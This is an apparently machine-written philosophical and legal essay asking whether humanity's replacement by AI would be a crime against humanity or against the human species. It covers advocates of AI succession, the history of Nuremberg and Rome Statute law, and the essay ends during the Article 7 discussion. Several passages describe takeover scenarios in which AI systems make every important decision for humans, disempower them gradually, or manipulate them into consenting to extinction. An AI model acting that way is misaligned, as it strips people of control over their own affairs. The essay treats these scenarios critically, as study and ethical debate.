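# Crimes against humanity and crimes against the human species: what each protects, and which fits replacement by AI

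## Three meanings of "humanity" and what a crime can be against

A crime against humanity is an offence under international law. The Allied powers defined it in 1945, in the Charter of the tribunal that tried the leaders of Nazi Germany at Nuremberg, and states revised the definition for the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. It now covers murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and comparable acts by people who knowingly take part in a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. A crime against the human species is a much rarer legal category. The phrase is a heading in the French penal code, covering eugenics and reproductive cloning, and a few people have proposed writing it into treaties.

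As legal categories, "crimes against humanity" and "crimes against the human species" refer to injuries to different things, though people use the phrases interchangeably in loose talk. The difference becomes important in the case of replacement by AI, in which AI systems take over humanity's place and human beings either die out or survive as a marginal remnant. The drafters of neither category had this case in mind. Replacement might be a crime against humanity, a crime against the human species, a new crime or no crime at all, depending on what "humanity" means and what it is for a crime to be against something.

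### What an offence protects, and whom it is against

The law of assault exists to protect people's bodies, and German criminal lawyers would call bodily integrity its *Rechtsgut*, translated as "legal good", "good-in-law" or "protected interest". The most influential modern definition comes from the German jurist Claus Roxin, in *The Legislation Critical Concept of Goods-in-law under Scrutiny*. He defines protected interests as all the circumstances and purposes that individuals need in order to develop freely and exercise their basic rights, together with whatever a state built on that aim needs in order to function. They include private interests, such as life, and public ones, such as honest courts. An assault directly reduces its victim's chances in life, while bribing a judge indirectly reduces everyone's.

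The injured party is the person, group or community that the offender acts against and must answer to. In the bar example, this seems to be the man with the broken jaw, and in a civil case it is. He can sue, and if he wins, he receives money to make good his loss. But state officials normally bring the criminal case, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* points out, they can continue it against the victim's wishes or drop it when he wants it to continue. The two cases also have different aims. Damages can repair the victim's loss even if they leave the offender no worse off, but a sentence that leaves the offender no worse off fails as punishment.

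One common explanation is that an offender must answer to the whole community whose law he broke. Hannah Arendt held a strong form of this view in the *Epilogue* to *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book on the trial of the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Europe's Jews. She wrote that the state prosecutes a murderer because he has violated the community's law, not because the Smith family has lost a husband, father and breadwinner. On a rival account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, a robber must answer to the person he robbed, and officials take charge because some victims are too frightened or too dependent on the offender to pursue him, while others would pursue him too far.

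Either way, the protected interest is separate from the injured party, and one can know the first while arguing about the second. Both accounts of the bar fight agree that the law protects the jaw but disagree about whom the attacker must face. Some offences have a clear protected interest and no individual victim, and bribery is the usual example.

Roxin wants the German idea of a protected interest to restrain legislators, so that the state does not punish conduct that injures no such interest. But Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to accept any limit of this kind in 2008, when it upheld the ban on sex between adult siblings, and Roxin agrees that only the constitution can bind a parliament. He also remarks that the concept plays no role in France or America, although the English-speaking "harm principle", which confines criminal law to harmful conduct, serves a similar purpose.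 The concept is therefore slightly foreign to a French offence, but one can ask what interest any offence protects, even where the courts do not use it.

### The word "humanity"

International law has no accepted definition of humanity. Atadjanov (2022), in *The Concept of Humanity in International Criminal Law*, looked for one in treaties and case law and concluded that lawyers have left the meaning to intuition. Ordinary usage supplies at least three. Humankind is all human beings taken together. Humanness is the quality of being human, which each person has. Humaneness is the virtue of compassion or kindness. (Atadjanov lists a fourth, human nature, in the sense of characteristic human ways of thinking and feeling, but in his own theory it becomes a component of humanness.)

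Crimes against humaneness, humanness and humankind would be different crimes. A guard who beats a prisoner for amusement offends against humaneness. A government that strips a group of its legal existence and tattoos numbers on its members denies their humanness, and it could do the same to a single person. Someone who releases a pathogen hoping to kill everybody attacks humankind.

The grammar of the phrase gives a hint about which meaning is intended. The legal philosopher David Luban has remarked that "crimes against humanity" is parallel to "crimes against peace", the Nuremberg Charter's name for waging aggressive war. Peace is a value, so if the parallel holds, "humanity" names a value too. Humanness is then the natural candidate, since humankind is a collection of people. The parallel is not conclusive, because "against" can also introduce victims, as in "crimes against children", but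 it fits the view that Atadjanov (2019) defends in *Humanness as a Protected Legal Interest of Crimes Against Humanity*. In the foreword to that book, the lawyer Sergey Sayapin considers the name "crimes against the civilian population", which he thinks would probably be more precise but would lack the ethical substance of the existing one. That name would also refer to a group of victims rather than a value.

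German has separate words for two meanings of "humanity". *Menschheit* means humankind, while *Menschlichkeit* usually means humaneness. German translators chose the second for the Nuremberg offence, which they rendered as *Verbrechen gegen die Menschlichkeit*. Arendt thought the choice absurd because it implied that the Nazis had merely lacked kindness, which she called "certainly the understatement of the century". She traced the mistake to the Charter itself, whose drafters had defined the offence through "inhuman" acts, as if it were a matter of excessive brutality in the course of a war. She preferred the phrase of the French prosecutor François de Menthon, a crime against the human status. She saw a plan to remove an entire people from the earth as a different crime from cruelty, and Eichmann, who claimed never to have hated Jews, illustrated how little personal cruelty it needs.

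The complaint is a little unfair, since the German word can also mean simply being human. An argument can also start from kindness and arrive at humankind, as the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch's did in 1947, according to Atadjanov. Radbruch went back to Cicero's *humanitas*, which he divided into education, love of one's fellow human beings, and human dignity. In his view, the Nazis had attacked all three, by destroying culture, by cruelty and by degradation, and he concluded that such crimes harm humanity as *Menschheit*, or humankind.

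Arendt's worry still applies despite that reply, and it has some force for AI because replacement by AI need not involve cruelty. If the offence were essentially a lack of compassion, a gentle, painless extermination would be a less serious instance of the crime. But if the offence injures humankind or humanness, it is hard to see why painlessness should matter much.

### Humankind and the human species

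"Humankind" and "the human species" mean the same thing in most sentences, but they differ when we consider how each changes over time. Humankind is a set of people, and whatever is good or bad for it is good or bad for some of them. The human species is a biological lineage, *Homo sapiens*, which continues as its members are born and die. Everyone who made up humankind in 1850 has since died, but the species has continued without interruption.

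Conversely, a plague that killed half the people on earth would be the worst catastrophe in the history of humankind but only a setback for the lineage, since the four billion or so survivors would far outnumber the people alive in 1850. Someone who cares about people and someone who cares about the lineage will therefore rank disasters differently, and they may disagree about whether a given event is a disaster at all. Many writers extend "humankind" to include people not yet born, but this adds people to the set without making it a lineage with a history of its own.

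A lineage can end, or it can continue with a different make-up. Survival is nearly a yes-or-no matter, because either enough people are left to have descendants or they are not. Composition is a matter of degree, and covers which genes people carry, how varied they are, and perhaps whether parents conceive their children or order them. An infection that made everyone sterile would threaten survival without altering any inherited trait. The birth of one cloned child would change composition very slightly and would not threaten survival.

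The French offences concern humanity's composition. So, to a lesser extent, does "hereditary health", one of the interests that the German court named in its 2008 ruling on incest. The court said it did not need to identify a protected interest, but it named some anyway, including the family and sexual self-determination. Roxin thinks its reasons are easy to refute. Arendt's *Epilogue* concerns a different sort of composition. She describes genocide as an attack on human diversity, meaning the plurality of peoples, which a murderer can destroy without harming the biological health of the species as a whole.

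Neither term covers people's loss of control over their own affairs. Suppose that a few hundred thousand people lived on in comfort under AI systems that made every important decision. The species would have survived. Its composition might have changed a good deal because later generations would have so few ancestors, or AI systems might have preserved it carefully, as zoos try to do for endangered animals. In either case, a biologist could report on the state of the species without mentioning the loss of control, which is what most people would mind.

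### Harm, wrong and a worse world

Whether an event injures anybody is a separate question from what it does to a lineage. To harm someone is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. To wrong someone is to treat an identifiable individual in a way that gives them a justified complaint. The man in the bar did both. A baker who ruins a rival by opening a better shop across the street harms him without wronging him. A burglar who sleeps a night in an empty house and leaves everything as he found it wrongs the owner, even if the owner never notices and loses nothing.

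The third idea is impersonal value, which a state of affairs has if it makes the world better or worse without being better or worse for anyone. For example, a cave full of prehistoric paintings might collapse after being sealed so deep that nobody would ever have found it. Some people feel that the world is poorer for that. Others say that nothing bad has happened if nobody has lost anything, and there is no agreed argument that settles the disagreement.

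Criminal law deals mainly with harms and wrongs. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff (2019) holds that the state may make conduct criminal only if it was already morally wrong, and that only "public" wrongs give the state a reason to do so. Roxin derives limits on criminal law from the idea of protected interests. He argues that immorality and taboo-breaking do not in themselves injure a protected interest, and that people who knowingly harm themselves injure no interest of others. He also argues that legislators may not invent a protected good too abstract to grasp. He uses the point about self-harm to criticize the German rule that makes a surgeon liable to punishment for transplanting a kidney from a willing donor to a stranger. He finds no injury for the law to prevent, because everyone involved agrees.

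Yet Roxin does not confine protection to human beings. He accepts the punishment of cruelty to animals, and he rejects the suggestion that such laws protect the feelings of human onlookers, because then nobody could object to cruelty in secret. The Spanish jurist Enrique Gimbernat had objected that animals have no rights. Roxin answers that an offender can injure a protected interest without violating anyone's rights, as environmental offences already show. This does not commit him to impersonal value, meaning value that does not depend on being good for anyone. A tortured dog is worse off, so the cruelty is bad for someone. Pollution is closer to an impersonal harm, although a poisoned river usually hurts somebody eventually. Roxin also relies on the protection of animals in European treaties and the German constitution, but he cites no comparable text that protects the continuation of a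 species.

His fellow jurist Luís Greco has proposed a test, which Roxin endorses, for when lawmakers may claim to be protecting a collective good. They may not do so if damaging that good would always injure an individual too. If someone killed all human beings, every death would already be an injury to somebody's life, so the test seems to make "the survival of the species" superfluous as a protected good. It would pass the test only if it could be lost without injury to any individual, as it would be if everyone freely chose to have no children and left the earth to AI systems. But under Roxin's own definition, which is tied to the free development of individuals, that case seems to involve no injury. If AI replaced humanity in that way, and no living person had a complaint, would the replacement have injured anything that criminal law protects?

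## Replacement by AI that wrongs no living person

Some ways of replacing humanity with AI would give every living person grounds for complaint, but there may be one that gives nobody any. Four cases help to distinguish them. Imposed childlessness comes first because each of the others differs from it in a single feature.

In imposed childlessness, someone releases an infection whose only effect is to make every human being sterile. People live out their lives in good health, AI systems gradually take over their work, and the last human being dies of old age. Three other cases change how people die, whether the species survives, or whether people agree. In the killing case, AI systems, or people who control them, kill everyone. In the dependent minority case, the infection misses a few hundred thousand people, whose descendants live in comfort while AI systems make every important decision.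 In consensual replacement, nobody releases an infection, and everyone freely decides to be the last generation and leave the world to AI systems.

| Case | Who dies early | Whose rights suffer | Does the species survive? | Does everyone agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killing | Everyone | Everyone's (life) | No | No |
| Imposed childlessness | Nobody | Everyone's (whether to have children) | No | No |
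| Dependent minority | Nobody | The sterilised majority's (children) and the survivors' (a say over their own affairs) | Yes | No |
| Consensual replacement | Nobody | Nobody's | No | Yes |

Killing people, imposing childlessness on them, or leaving a surviving minority dependent on AI systems would all leave obvious victims. Sterilising people without their agreement violates their rights even though it shortens nobody's life, and the surviving minority would have grounds to complain about losing control even if the AI systems treated them kindly. Consensual replacement has no obvious victim, and the more careful advocates of replacement say this is the version they want.

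### How long humanity would take to disappear

Suppose births stopped tomorrow. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so everyone now alive would be dead in about 120 years. People could start having children again for roughly the first 50 years, until the girls born today reached menopause, or for longer if they had stored embryos. After 70 years nobody would be under 70, and machines would have to do nearly all the nursing, farming and repairs.

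Humanity could also shrink instead of stopping. If the average couple has one child, each generation is half the size of the one before, so 8 billion people leave 8 billion divided by 2ⁿ after *n* generations. That is about 7.8 million people after 10 generations and about 7,600 after 20. After 32 generations there are two people left, and after 33 the figure falls below one. At 30 years to a generation, the process takes about 1,000 years. (Treating everyone now alive as one generation is crude, but it hardly affects the date.)

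On the slow route, the later generations would number 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on, which adds up to another 8 billion people. That is as many as are alive today, and all of them would have to go along with a plan their ancestors made. If births stopped immediately, nobody would be born who could object later.

### The argument that nobody has a complaint

The argument that consensual replacement wrongs nobody has three premises:

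- Nobody kills or coerces anyone.
- Everyone is at liberty to have no children.
- People who never exist have no complaint about it.

If these premises cover everyone who might complain, no person has been wronged. Duff's principle is that the state may punish only what was already morally wrong. Anyone who accepts it would then have to find a wrong with no victim before calling the replacement a crime.

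By definition, this case involves no killing or coercion, though one can doubt that any real event would fit the description.

The liberty to have no children is about as secure as any. Most people think that a couple who decide against having children owe nobody an explanation, and that a law compelling them to have some would be monstrous. If everyone made that decision, humanity would go extinct, but it would be hard to say whose decision became wrong, or when. Similarly, one person walking across a lawn does no harm, but everyone doing it damages the grass. The lawn recovers if some people go round, and humanity survives if some people have children. That is no problem if enough people want children, but if nobody does, the remedy is a duty to have them, which some people would have to carry out unwillingly.

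The premise about people who never exist is more controversial. It rests on the idea that a complaint needs someone to hold it. A couple who stop at two children do not wrong a third child, because no third child exists. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute this in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. They respond to the philosophers Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who had each argued that the loss of future good lives is not part of what makes extinction wrong, and had both assumed that merely possible people have no claim to exist. If possible people do have such a claim, it must be weak, or every couple who used contraception would be denying the strong claims of many possible people. But weak claims might still matter in the case of extinction, where the number of claimants could be enormous and the parents' reasons for not having children might be no stronger than usual.

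### Parfit's non-identity problem

People often confuse this question with the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The problem arises because each of us comes from a particular egg and sperm, as a December 2020 article in the New Statesman explains, so if our parents had conceived a little later, somebody else would have existed instead. Large policies affect who meets whom and when, and Toby Handfield estimates in *A good exit* that after about a hundred years, a policy will probably have produced a set of people none of whom would have existed under a different policy.

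Suppose a government uses up its country's natural resources, and two centuries later people there are poor but have lives worth living. They cannot complain that the policy left them worse off, because under a thriftier policy they would never have existed. Most people think the government acted wrongly anyway, and the problem is to explain why.

Parfit's problem involves future people who can ask whether they have grounds for complaint, but consensual replacement leaves no such people. Some solutions to the non-identity problem therefore do not carry over. For example, one might say that the government violated its successors' right to a decent inheritance, whether or not it made them worse off. That may be a good answer to Parfit's problem, but it requires successors to hold the right.

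Another solution is to compare populations instead of individuals and say that the thrifty policy is better because the people it produces would have better lives. For extinction without successors, we would have to compare a population with none at all, and philosophers disagree more about how to do that. Handfield sorts their theories into three types. Optimistic theories count an extra good life as an improvement. Pessimistic theories count a typical extra life as a loss. Indifferent theories tend to treat populations made up of different people as equally good or impossible to rank. Only an optimistic theory makes the absence of future people bad in itself, and even that would show only that the world was worse, not that anyone had been wronged.

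The non-identity problem does come up on the slow route. Someone in the 25th shrinking generation, which would have about 240 members, might resent living in the last human village, but he owes his existence to the policy he resents. The dependent minority's descendants face the same difficulty if they complain that the takeover left them worse off. It would be better for them to complain that the AI systems are denying them a say now, because that complaint does not depend on how they came to exist.

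### The defenders of replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) turns the non-identity problem into an argument for extinction. Shiller starts from the widely accepted principle that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who those generations are. For example, we should not go on heating the planet for profit. He then argues that we should also make small sacrifices to leave future generations much better off.

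The obvious reply is that making people worse off is more serious than failing to make them better off. Shiller answers that a choice that determines who exists does neither, because it produces either one group of people at one level of well-being or a different group at another. He thinks that if we have a duty not to choose the lower level, we should expect a matching duty to choose the higher one.

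Shiller also assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, senility and unfulfillable desires. These beings would have better lives than ours, and the same land, energy and raw materials could support more of them. He concludes that once we can build them, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race".

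Shiller's proposal is gentler than that phrase suggests, since he rules out both force and suicide. He imagines humanity either being replaced in a single generational change or gradually dying out, and he insists that the last human beings would have to live in reasonable comfort, with each other and their artificial progeny for company. He claims that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing", not that it is a duty, and he allows that people may have a right to have natural children. For those who want to keep humanity for the sake of diversity, he suggests preserving a token number of human beings in small communities. This comes close to the dependent minority, except that people would have agreed to it.

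Shiller considers the objection that medicine and genetics could improve human beings instead. He replies that building new minds will probably be easier than repairing old ones, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. This seems reasonable if one grants his assumptions, of which the one about consciousness is the weakest. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds, but says this doubt doesn't affect the moral question. He is right, but the doubt matters a great deal to anyone thinking of acting on his conclusion. If the successors felt nothing, humanity would have given up its future for nobody's benefit, and no one would be left to correct the mistake. Shiller also concedes that the whole paper could be read as a refutation of its own assumptions.

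The idea that AI systems are humanity's children predates this argument and appears in the title of the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) still names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as the sources of today's hopes for a technological paradise. The comparison is persuasive because parents expect to die before their children and don't usually regard this as a defeat. But parents don't normally expect their children to be the reason other people have none, as AI systems would be if they replaced humanity.

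Its best-known current advocate is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no government or organisation that gives it a unified point of view, and no consensus about how to run the world; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions; that they will not stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard these successors as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by, and he encourages people to take the positive view. He also said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

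Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured by them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He wanted to know what kind of change was coming before accepting it. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is pretty bad.

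Sutton predicts that the succession is inevitable but also wants it to be voluntary, and the two are in tension. If nobody can prevent the succession, people's refusal would change nothing. Unanimous agreement is also unlikely if, as he remarks, humanity has no consensus on how to run the world.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that in some contexts we should regard them more as citizens than as tools. He may be right, but citizens are entitled to live alongside other citizens, not to replace them.

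In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David A. Price on people he called the "cheerful apocalyptics". *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Frank Landymore, reports that Sutton told Price that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor" to humankind. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued in 2015 that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Landymore objects that these people treat humanity as expendable while giving it a central role in the cosmos as a stepping stone. The objection is weak, since something can be vital at one stage and dispensable later. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic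 of the group, says that few people think this way but that those who do hold positions of great influence. This is more worrying, because if he is right, they could bring about a replacement that nobody else had agreed to.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) places the head of OpenAI in the same camp. Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He prefers the merger, so he is an advocate of extinction only if, as the article claims, people who had uploaded their minds would no longer be human in any sense that matters. The article also objects that most people would not choose to upload themselves and most of the rest might never get the offer, so a merger that some people freely chose would still be imposed on everyone else. That objection doesn't depend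 on whether uploaded people would still be human.

### What living people would lose

Shiller's argument works only if replacement harms the living comparatively little. An extinction could be very bad for the people who lived through it even if it shortened nobody's life.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She assesses these reasons as a contractualist, holding that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and counting only the objections that individuals could raise on their own behalf. She finds only the last two reasons admissible. Replacement by killing is then plainly wrong, and imposed childlessness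 is wrong at least for the distress it causes. Whether consensual replacement is wrong depends almost entirely on whether the last generation would suffer.

James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, compares the prospect of being the last generation to learning that one is infertile after planning to have children. Handfield explains that the comparison might also apply to people who never wanted a family, because much of what people work on needs successors to succeed fully, and imminent extinction would cut it short.

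In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler makes the stronger claim that the disappearance of humanity is a greater threat to our ability to value things than the prospect of our own deaths. He asks us to imagine learning that a meteor will destroy all human life 30 days after our own natural death. In *After the Meteor Strike* (London Review of Books), Amia Srinivasan raises a natural doubt about this example, since people surely care more about themselves and those they love than about an undifferentiated humankind. Scheffler's infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, avoids this difficulty. As Mark Johnston describes it in his review of the book, also titled *Death and the Afterlife* (Boston Review), nobody has had a baby for over 25 years and the human race is dying out, but no one dies early, including people's loved ones. Scheffler thinks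 that many ordinary activities would still lose their point.

Scheffler explains this reaction partly by the ways people value things, such as wanting to preserve what they care about. The philosopher Cholbi thinks the reaction doesn't depend on such attitudes. In his view, someone who cared only about experiences and results, had no interest in preserving anything and thought about the future impersonally would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continued. If he is right, defenders of replacement could not avoid the problem by persuading people to be less sentimental.

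These claims are strong objections to imposed childlessness, which is almost exactly the situation in *The Children of Men*. They are weaker objections to consensual replacement, because the people in the novel did not choose their fate. People who had chosen to be the last generation might have accepted it, just as a couple who choose not to have children are in a different position from a couple who cannot.

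Defenders of replacement can also say that the last generation would have successors. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful, in part by supplying what Scheffler calls a collective afterlife, meaning human-like lives that continue after our own. Handfield's account gives this suggestion some support. He represents the well-being of generation *i* as

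*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

where *n* is the total number of generations. The private goods *pᵢ* are those that a generation produces and enjoys by itself, like food and health. The shared goods *sᵢ(n)* come from later generations continuing its projects, so they depend on how many generations follow. Handfield says that the later contributors need not belong to our biological species, but that there must be cultural continuity between them and us. A discovery by unrelated aliens in a distant galaxy would do nothing for us. AI systems that carried on human medicine, law and music might therefore preserve the last generation's shared goods, while AI systems that lost interest in these things would be more like the aliens.

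If the shared goods did disappear, the last generation would be harmed but not necessarily wronged. The loss would wrong them only if each person had a claim on others to have children, and the liberty to have none rules that out. In consensual replacement, the people who lose these goods have also accepted the loss. Scheffler's argument, if sound, gives people a powerful reason to refuse replacement, but it doesn't show that they would wrong anyone by agreeing to it.

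Handfield explains why that reason will always be strongest for the people who have to decide. Because the stars will burn out, some human generation must be the last. Lenman infers that from an impersonal standpoint it makes "no very obvious difference" when this happens. Handfield replies that putting off extinction always benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last. The people who become the last generation in its place cannot complain, because they would not otherwise have existed. A generation that volunteers to be the last therefore gives up something of its own in the hope of a benefit to others that only a theory like Shiller's can identify.

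Replacement that wrongs no living person might still wrong the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity and whose sacrifices would become less worthwhile. This argument requires the dead to have claims against the living, which many philosophers doubt. It is also weaker for some sacrifices than others. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom got what he died for, and few would say that his grandchildren wronged him by remaining childless. The argument is stronger for people who worked for humanity's distant future, such as the founders of a library, but AI successors who used the library might satisfy the founders too.

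### Whether everyone could really agree

Consensual replacement could fail even if only one person in a thousand refused. Those 8 million people would go on having children, and with three per couple, their numbers would grow by half each generation and return to about 8 billion after 17 generations, or roughly 500 years. Preventing this would mean stopping the refusers by force, which would make it a case of imposed childlessness for them. Shiller respects a right to refuse, so his proposal, if followed faithfully, would probably shrink the human population without causing extinction.

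Another difficulty is that children alive on the day of the agreement cannot consent to it, though it affects them most. An 80-year-old gives up very little by agreeing to no more births. A newborn will spend her last decades in an emptying world where she may have no younger human being to talk to, however good the machines are. Her agreement might still come in time, because she could reverse the decision when she grew up. But it would have to be real agreement, and she would be giving it in a society that had spent 20 years closing its maternity wards and primary schools and had told her since childhood that she was one of the last.

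Even an adult's agreement counts for little if she doesn't understand what she is agreeing to, could not have refused, or was manipulated into it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't discuss agreement to extinction, but the future it describes would weaken agreement in all these ways. It argues that humans could lose control of civilisation without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That need disappears as AI systems take over these roles. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.

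In the milder version of the scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might not notice their loss of influence because they remain rich in absolute terms and the economy booms. Refusing would also become harder, because companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion. In the extreme version, AI systems could manipulate people well enough to override their judgment. A worldwide vote for replacement held under these conditions would reflect the AI systems' influence and be very weak evidence of what people wanted.

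Defenders of replacement could reply that all wishes have causes. Parents, religions and advertisers also influence the desire for children, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves observe that culture shapes what people want. If outside influence were enough to invalidate consent, nobody would ever have consented to having a baby. The reply is fair, but here the influence would come from the party that stood to inherit everything. Courts closely examine a will that leaves an estate to the dying person's carer, even though everyone who writes a will has been influenced by somebody.

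The scenario also suggests how humanity might dwindle without any agreement, which is probably more realistic than a worldwide pact. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to offer more affection, patience and understanding than other people can. A woman with a devoted artificial partner and no prospect of paid work might never start a family. Nobody has sterilised her and her choice looks free, but she has agreed only to her own childlessness, not to the end of the species. Whether this wrongs her depends on how it came about. A company that designed its companions to keep customers from forming families would have wronged them, but blame would be harder to assign if the market produced the same result without anyone intending it.

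One can doubt the forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, pointing out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. If progress stalled, or if people reacted in time, the loss might never happen. But this doubt does little to defend consensual replacement, which also requires AI systems to become good enough to inherit the world. Advocates of replacement would have to explain how AI systems could become that capable while people stayed independent enough to decide freely about them.

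Suppose everyone alive agrees to humanity's replacement by AI, including the youngest once they have grown up, and anyone may back out while there is still time. The AI systems stay out of the debate, look after the last generation well and continue the work its members cared about. It is very hard to name a living person whom this replacement would wrong. Such a replacement is very unlikely, but an imaginary case can still test a definition. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon uses a voluntary extinction in discussing her proposal for a new international crime. Anyone who thinks this replacement would still be wrong has to say that the dead or people who might have existed have claims on us, or that the human species has value apart from its members.

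## Crimes against humanity in law, from Nuremberg to the Rome Statute

A court could convict someone of bringing about human extinction only if the conduct matched the definition of an offence. Of the two categories, only crimes against humanity has a definition that most states accept. States developed it over most of the twentieth century, mainly to settle when outsiders may punish what a government does to its own people. They were not addressing human extinction, but their wording determines which of the four replacement cases the offence covers.

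### From the Armenian massacres to Nuremberg

The phrase "crimes against humanity" is older than the legal offence. Irvin-Erickson, in *Hersch Lauterpacht and Early Formulations of Crimes Against Humanity*, traces it to Robespierre, who in 1792 called the deposed Louis XVI a criminal towards humanity. George Washington Williams, an African American lawyer, seems to have been the first to use it in English, in an 1890 letter to the US Secretary of State about King Leopold's regime in the Congo.

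The term "crimes against humanity" entered diplomacy in May 1915, when France, Britain and Russia condemned the massacres of Armenians as new crimes of Turkey "against humanity and civilization" and promised to hold members of the Ottoman government personally responsible. Moir (2006), in *Crimes Against Humanity in Historical Perspective*, reports that the lawyer Roger Clark thought this important because the victims were a minority whom their own government was killing, the threat was against individuals, and the three powers made no serious attempt to connect the killings with the world war. But the declaration did not mention international law, and it had no effect on Turkish conduct.

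After the First World War, a commission at the Paris Peace Conference proposed to try people for breaking "the laws of humanity" as well as the laws of war. Its American members, Robert Lansing and James Brown Scott, objected that a court can apply only existing law and must leave breaches of the moral law to another forum. They added that there was "no fixed and universal standard of humanity", so verdicts would depend on each judge's conscience. They cited the seventeenth-century jurist John Selden, who had compared leaving justice to the Lord Chancellor's conscience to using the Chancellor's foot as the unit of length.

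Lansing may have had other motives, since he opposed nearly every proposal for international punishment. But his objection was a good one, and it prevailed. The Treaty of Versailles covered only war crimes. The Treaty of Sèvres would have made Turkey hand over those responsible for the massacres, but it never came into force, and the treaty that replaced it in 1923 contained an amnesty. Later drafters met the objection by listing particular acts, so an act missing from the list is not a crime against humanity, however inhuman it may be.

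The Allies faced a related problem in 1945, because war crimes were offences against the other side's people and so did not cover what the Nazis had done to German Jews. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, took up a suggestion by the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht and proposed a separate heading of crimes against humanity. Article 6(c) of the Nuremberg Charter covered murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and other inhumane acts against any civilian population, before or during the war. It also covered persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. These acts were punishable "whether or not in violation of the law of the country where perpetrated", so the defendants could not plead that German law had allowed them.

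Article 6(c) also required a connection with another crime within the tribunal's jurisdiction, which in practice meant aggressive war or war crimes. Jackson wanted this limit. He told the other Allies that Germany's treatment of its own inhabitants was not their affair unless it was part of a plan for an illegal war, and he acknowledged that the United States sometimes treated minorities unfairly.

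The International Law Commission's *Projet de rapport de la Commission du droit international* (2015) explains that the English and French texts originally had a semicolon after "during the war", where the Russian text had a comma. With the semicolon, the connection requirement could be read as applying only to persecution. The Allies changed it to a comma in October 1945, which extended the requirement to murder, extermination and the other listed acts. The judges accordingly refused to punish anything done before September 1939 as a crime against humanity, although they recognised that the Nazis had already been murdering opponents, persecuting Jews and running concentration camps.

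The requirement of a connection with war disappeared over the next fifty years. The commission, a body of lawyers that drafts treaties for the United Nations, left it out of its definition in 1950, though it still thought that crimes committed before a war had to be linked to one. The Security Council required an armed conflict when it set up the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, but the tribunal's appeal judges held in 1995 that customary law no longer required one. The statute of the Rwanda tribunal and the Rome Statute both omitted the requirement. Replacement by AI could therefore be a crime against humanity even in peacetime.

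### The elements of Article 7

The war had given outsiders a reason to intervene and had separated international crimes from ordinary ones. In the Rome Statute, the contextual element serves both purposes instead. Under Article 7 (International Criminal Court, 2021), certain acts are crimes against humanity when someone commits them as part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and knows of the attack.

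The acts that can be crimes against humanity are murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, unlawful imprisonment, torture, sexual violence (including enforced sterilisation), persecution, enforced disappearance, apartheid, and other similar inhumane acts that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury. A single act is enough for a conviction if it is part of a larger attack, so a guard who murders one prisoner can be guilty.

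An attack need not involve armed force. Article 7 defines it as a course of conduct in which people commit the listed acts many times, in line with the policy of a state or organisation. Neuman (2019), in *What Counts as a Crime Against Humanity?*, points out that this definition, read literally, does not require physical violence. He worries that a treaty adopting it might oblige states to prosecute judges and jailers in the many countries that detain too many suspects before trial. The International Criminal Court has not had to narrow the definition, because only extreme situations reach it. A prosecutor would need the literal reading in a case about a painless infection that sterilised everyone.

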